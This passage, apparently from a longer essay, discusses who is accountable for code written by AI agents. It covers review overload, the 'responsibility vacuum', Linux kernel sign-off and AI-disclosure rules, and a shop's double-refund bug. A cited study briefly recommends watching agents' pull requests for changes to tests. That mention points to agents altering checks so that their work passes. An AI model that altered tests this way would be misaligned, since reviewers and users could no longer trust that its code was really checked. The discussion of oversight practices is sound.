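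A moral crumple zone (Elish, 2019) is the person nearest a failure, who takes the blame for it despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Tom fits this description if the shop gave him far more code than he could read and then blamed him for the fault, but not if he had a free afternoon and approved the change without looking. The vendors' terms don't single Tom out, because the customer is usually a company, so the shop decides how much of the blame to pass on to him.

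Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, describe a third problem, in which an organisation makes a decision that nobody has both the authority to make and the capacity to understand. Capacity here means enough time, attention and information to work out what a change does and how it might fail. They compare the number of changes that need approval with the number a person can properly check.

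Suppose Tom receives 40 changes in an eight-hour day and needs half an hour to understand each one. He can check 16, so he has 2.5 times as much work as he can do properly. If he approves all 40, he has 12 minutes for each. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that once this ratio passes some threshold, review becomes a ritual in which people approve whatever passes the tests. They add that more automatic tests can make this worse, because busy reviewers look at the results instead of the code.

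GitHub's rule against approving a change you requested could contribute to a vacuum. Ruth may understand the refund change best because she asked for it, but the reviewer whose approval counts is Tom, who may not have time to understand it. The rule is still sensible, because Ruth may have overlooked the same thing as the agent, but it only helps if the shop gives Tom time to review.

Romanchuk and Bondar offer no data, and they assume that the organisation keeps approving changes as fast as agents produce them. Tom could instead check 16 changes and leave 24 waiting. Something similar happened in the .NET and DataFusion projects, where agents' pull requests piled up. Romanchuk and Bondar's point about tests is also only partly right. A test that clicked the refund button twice would have caught the fault without Tom's help. Shoppers would have received the right refunds, even though Tom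 still wouldn't have understood the code.

Organisations have three options: produce fewer changes, make someone answerable for a whole system or batch of changes, or let software decide and accept liability for the results. DataFusion tries the first by limiting open pull requests. The second would suit Ruth's shop well, because a manager who answered for the whole refund system would have a reason to care how many changes Tom had to review.

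### Who signs for AI-assisted code in Linux

The developers of the Linux kernel require a person to answer for every change. Contributors certify their right to submit code with a "Signed-off-by" line, as the Eclipse Foundation once required. Under the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, AI agents must not add this line, because only humans can legally certify this. The person who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code, check that its licence is compatible and take full responsibility for it. Under these rules, a member of the Repairnator team could have signed for its patches under their own name.

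The kernel's rules also require evidence. An AI assistant that finds a bug must try to reproduce it, unless the bug is trivial, then write a fix and test it. It must state anything it couldn't do and leave the result for a person to review and send. This gives maintainers some evidence they can check beyond a signature, which shows only that someone made a promise.

Linux also keeps a more useful record of review than a bare approval. For example, the patch *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (Brauner, 2026) carries two sign-offs and three "Reviewed-by" lines. A reviewer who gives a "Reviewed-by" line states that they carried out a technical review, and the line stays in the kernel's permanent history. The reviewer could be lying or careless, but readers can still see by name who claimed to have done the check.

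Kernel developers found it harder to agree on how to record the use of AI. At a summit in late 2025, they settled on human accountability and disclosure of tools, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Under the resulting rules for Linux 7.0, contributors were asked to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool and its model version. In July 2026, Brauner proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). He argued that naming products gave their makers free advertising and gave developers little information. Jonathan Corbet, who handled the patch, pointed out in the discussion that at least one maintainer was already removing the tags before accepting code.

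The shorter tag did not last long, and by early November the kernel's rules no longer required it. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of 18,533 commits in a version under development carried the tag, though developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others ignored it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a kernel maintainer who had wanted to keep the tag, came to support removing it. Torvalds, who created Linux, argued that developers should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use.

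Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch. According to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers agreed that contributors should explain this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers then have the information when it is most useful, but it doesn't enter the code's history. LPAR objects that nobody will be able to tell later whether AI-written code caused a rise in faults. That is a real loss, but the tags would have been a poor basis for such a study because so much of the untagged code also came from AI.

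Like the kernel, Matplotlib and NumPy expect a person to check AI-generated code and submit it. Matplotlib goes further than the kernel by reserving some tasks for human newcomers. All three projects depend on contributors being honest about whether they have read the code.

### Whether the submitter should answer for the code

Holding the submitter answerable for the code gives maintainers one person to approach first, as holding Repairnator's operator answerable does. Maintainers don't have to prove how much of the code an AI wrote, and the submitter has a reason to test the code before sending it.

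The main objection is that a person can approve a change without really controlling it. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, ask whether approving a large pull request from an agent counts as meaningful control. They point out that an agent adding a feature may also decide how long to keep people's data or whether a new screen works for blind users. If a developer approves the whole request, perhaps nobody has deliberately made those choices.

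Lack of time is also a problem for reviewers. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that a reviewer gave up part of their work because low-quality AI patches were wasting too much time. Telling such reviewers that they are fully responsible for every approval would not give them more time, and it might persuade more of them to leave.

However, the objection applies much more to reviewers than to submitters. Ruth controls how many pull requests she submits, while Tom has to review whatever arrives. If she doesn't understand an agent's change, she can ask for a smaller one, get help or not submit it. A volunteer who sends unread code to Linux can't reasonably blame a lack of time, because nobody made them send it. Tom should be responsible for what he claims to have checked, and whoever turns on automatic approval for its settings.

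Cheong and colleagues recommend keeping agents' pull requests small enough to review, watching for changes to tests, and recording who approved what. Choices such as how long to keep data are easier to notice in a small request. But splitting a 2,000-line change into ten parts still leaves Tom with 2,000 lines to read, so the shop may also have to accept fewer changes.

An employee has less freedom than a volunteer. If Ruth's manager expects her to submit 40 agent-written changes a day, she can't read them all properly, and she might lose her job if she refuses. The shop set that pace and gained from it, so it should be held responsible for the double refunds before she is.
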